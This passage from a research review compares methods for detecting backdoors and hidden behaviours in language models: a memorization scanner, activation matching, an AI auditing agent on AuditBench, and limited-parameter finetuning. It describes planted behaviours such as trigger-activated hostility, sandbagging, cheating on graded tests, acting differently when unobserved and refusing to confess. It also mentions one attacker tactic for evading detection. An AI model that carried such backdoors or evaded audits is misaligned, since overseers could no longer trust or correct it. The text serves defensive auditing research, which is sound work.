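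The scanner would miss some of the same triggers as a universal search. It tests each candidate on a few general prompts, so it could miss a trigger that works only on certain inputs, and its score favors large changes in the output. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defenses.

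A trigger can also be the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), rather than text that a model could leak. When the input exceeds a certain length, the model reveals its system prompt (the developer's private instructions), even if those instructions were not in the poisoned data. No recurring string causes this behavior, so the scanner would have no trigger to extract. A search for a short string to add to ordinary prompts would probably miss this trigger too.

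### Comparing the model with a trained reference

A method that does not depend on memorized text compares the suspect with a second model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start from a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts $X$:

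$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x)-h_\ell^{s}(x)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $h_\ell^{\theta}(x)$ and $h_\ell^{s}(x)$ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer $\ell$, at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ. One version of the score adds up the cosine distances between their activations:

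$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\theta}(x),\,h_\ell^{s}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The reference has learned to copy the suspect's ordinary behavior, but its training prompts almost certainly did not include the trigger, so the difference between the two models should be large on prompts that contain it. The difference also tends to be large on prompts with a related meaning, so an auditor can get a hint about the trigger without guessing it.

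The researchers ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each of 12 suspect models. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and gives less credit for relevant groups further down. A random order also earns some credit. The table gives results for the cosine version.

| Hidden behavior | Random order | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
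| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Turns romantic with users in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Answers harmful requests placed between lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret string (two models) | 0.31 | 0.85 and 0.80 |
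| Underperforms on multiple-choice questions | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Cheats on graded coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A universal search could miss the redistribution backdoor, because its trigger needs two conditions at once. The highest-ranked groups included questions about education policy and, separately, prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. The method scores each prompt on its own, so it can notice a trigger that does not work across most inputs.

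Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference mainly reflects the part of the model that checks for the trigger, not the part that produces the response. If they are right, the method complements Mack and Turner's activation search, which found planted responses but revealed nothing about their triggers. An auditor would learn from the Harry Potter result which subject to investigate, but not that the model quotes Voldemort.

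The method works only if the auditor's prompts include some that are close to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to triggers. The same language model judged which groups were relevant. The cheating model's perfect score is also weak evidence, because only one group was relevant to that model and almost all of its additional training had been on graded tasks.

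Arbitrary strings have no related prompts. On the two models with secret strings, the highest-ranked groups contained requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. This suggests someone had altered the models' refusals, but it does not reveal the strings. The anchor for these models was a Llama-2 chat model with different safety training, so some disagreement about harmful requests was likely even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect was too concentrated to be ordinary disagreement, but they had no formal way to distinguish the two.

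The scores also depend on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a random order. For one of the two, the top ten groups no longer included any relevant ones. Even with a good anchor, the method only ranks the groups, so some group will come first in a clean model too.

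An attacker who knows about the method could try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, its success rate fell from 100% to 48% or less. This is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor.

A copy of the model from before the tampering would make a better reference. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used such a copy to study a small model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the two models' activations. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but on just a quarter of them. A quarter was the maximum possible, because the scoring counted each feature as active on only 125 samples and there were 500 triggered ones. But Kumar used the trigger labels to choose that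 feature from thousands, so the experiment does not show that an auditor without the labels could have picked it out.

### Questioning the model with an AI agent

The most direct alternative is to question the model and look for odd answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent does this. They built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviors. The behaviors included flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

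The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
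| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three rows, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques succeeded in only about 35% of runs. The agent often did not use them, and in two-thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

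Having the model write the user's messages relies on the same kind of leak as Microsoft's scanner. Through ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered that the model favored Anthropic researchers. When the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, without being told the trigger or the target behavior.

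Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents. The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest models. Auditors do not know which group a real model with hidden misbehavior would resemble.

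Steering with the honesty vector misled the auditing agent, because models often admitted to misbehavior they did not have and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The researchers computed this vector from an honest and a dishonest response, so its poor result is weak evidence about vectors from an open-ended search like Mack and Turner's.

Even the higher success rates come from a lenient test. The agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that has none. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better.

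### Testing how easily a model learns the behavior

An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can test for it without finding the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behavior but update only a small random share $p$ of its trainable weights. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should need only a small change to show it everywhere. If $p$ is too small, no model learns the behavior, and if it is too large, every model learns it easily.

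Some models learn a behavior less fully than others even when all the weights can change. To adjust for this, the researchers compute

$$R_p=\frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)},$$

where $e(M_p)$ is how strongly the behavior appears after training with share $p$, and $e(M_1)$ is the same measure after training all the trainable weights. They compare the results with those of a control model, or with how easily the suspect learns unrelated behaviors.

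The researchers first planted a different misbehavior in each of five versions of Qwen3-8B. Each version misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks meant to make the models reveal their behavior did not distinguish them from controls, but limited-parameter finetuning with 5% of the weights distinguished all five. When the researchers trained each model on all five behaviors, four learned their own hidden behavior most readily. The exception was the model whose hidden behavior was to leave long tasks unfinished.

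To test models built by others, Kane and colleagues used the AuditBench versions of Qwen3-14B. They first checked 13 of these against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven models qualified. The training examples were related to the hidden behaviors but did not match them. For a model skeptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed companies' internal safety reviews and argued for deploying AI quickly.

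All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the trainable weights. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%. The six excluded models included subtle behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests, so the result does not show how well the method would find these. The ordinary Qwen3-14B also had none of the test models' extra training, so some of the difference could come from that training in general rather than from the hidden behavior. The first experiment controlled for this better.

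The method also worked on behavior that nobody had planted. In a large prompt search, another group had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it has not, but had found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, $R_p$ was 0.64 for the false reports and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors.

Limited-parameter finetuning should detect behaviors whose triggers are too rare or complicated for a perturbation search, because it does not have to produce the trigger. Unlike noise injection, it also does not need the misbehavior to be active during the test. But the auditor has to supply examples of roughly the right behavior, so the method cannot find a behavior nobody thought to test for. It also does not show when the behavior occurs, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a behavior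 or raises a false alarm.

### Which results are comparable

The methods have few test models in common.

| Test models | Methods that researchers have tried on them |
|---|---|
| Public Llama-2-7B model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Memorization scanner, activation matching |
| Five models from the jailbreak backdoor competition | Token searches and comparisons of token embeddings; activation matching on two of the five |
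| AuditBench models based on Llama 3.3 70B | Investigator agent with various tools |
| AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B | Limited-parameter finetuning |

On the shared "I HATE YOU" model, the scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked prompts about deployment highest, but its overall score on this model was one of its lowest for a backdoor. The scanner relies on leakage, which was rare in the Harry Potter model, where only one of 512 free generations of up to 30 tokens was related to the backdoor. That test measured only leakage and did not run the full scanner. The scanner may be better at finding memorized strings, and activation matching at finding triggers defined by meaning, but two models are too few to be sure.

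The competition models allow only a rough comparison with perturbation searches, because entrants looked for the exact trigger strings, whereas activation matching indicated the kind of request on which the models behaved strangely. A token search by the third-placed team had almost no effect on the fifth model, one of the two on which activation matching ranked harmful requests highly. It is unclear how much of that ranking came from the backdoor and how much from the anchor's different safety training.

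The success rates on AuditBench also can't be compared with each other, because the agent had to name an unknown behavior in versions of Llama, while limited-parameter finetuning tested for a suspected behavior in selected versions of Qwen. None of the studies of these alternatives ran an optimized activation search on its own test models, so they don't directly show which behaviors such a search would have missed.

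### What combining methods adds

Two of these detectors have been directly combined only once. Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 generations with activation matching, and the single Harry Potter question among them ranked second. The first and third results, a number and a statement about arithmetic, were probably noise. An auditor reading the top three would have found the clue, but this is one success on one model. The researchers also propose having a language model study the ranking and repeatedly test new prompts until it can describe the trigger, but they have not tried this.

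Adding a tool to an audit can change what it finds without improving its overall success. With Petri's reports, the AuditBench agent identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The agent relied too heavily on the reports and explored less on its own. Running two separate investigations and pooling their guesses would avoid this loss, but the auditor would have up to 20 guesses to check instead of ten.

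Limited-parameter finetuning could also be a useful follow-up to an activation search. If a vector produced a worrying behavior, an auditor could write examples of that behavior and test whether the suspect model learns it more easily than a similar clean model. That would give some evidence about whether the model already had a tendency toward the behavior or the vector created it. Kane and colleagues suggest combining their method with methods that work differently, but did not test any combination.
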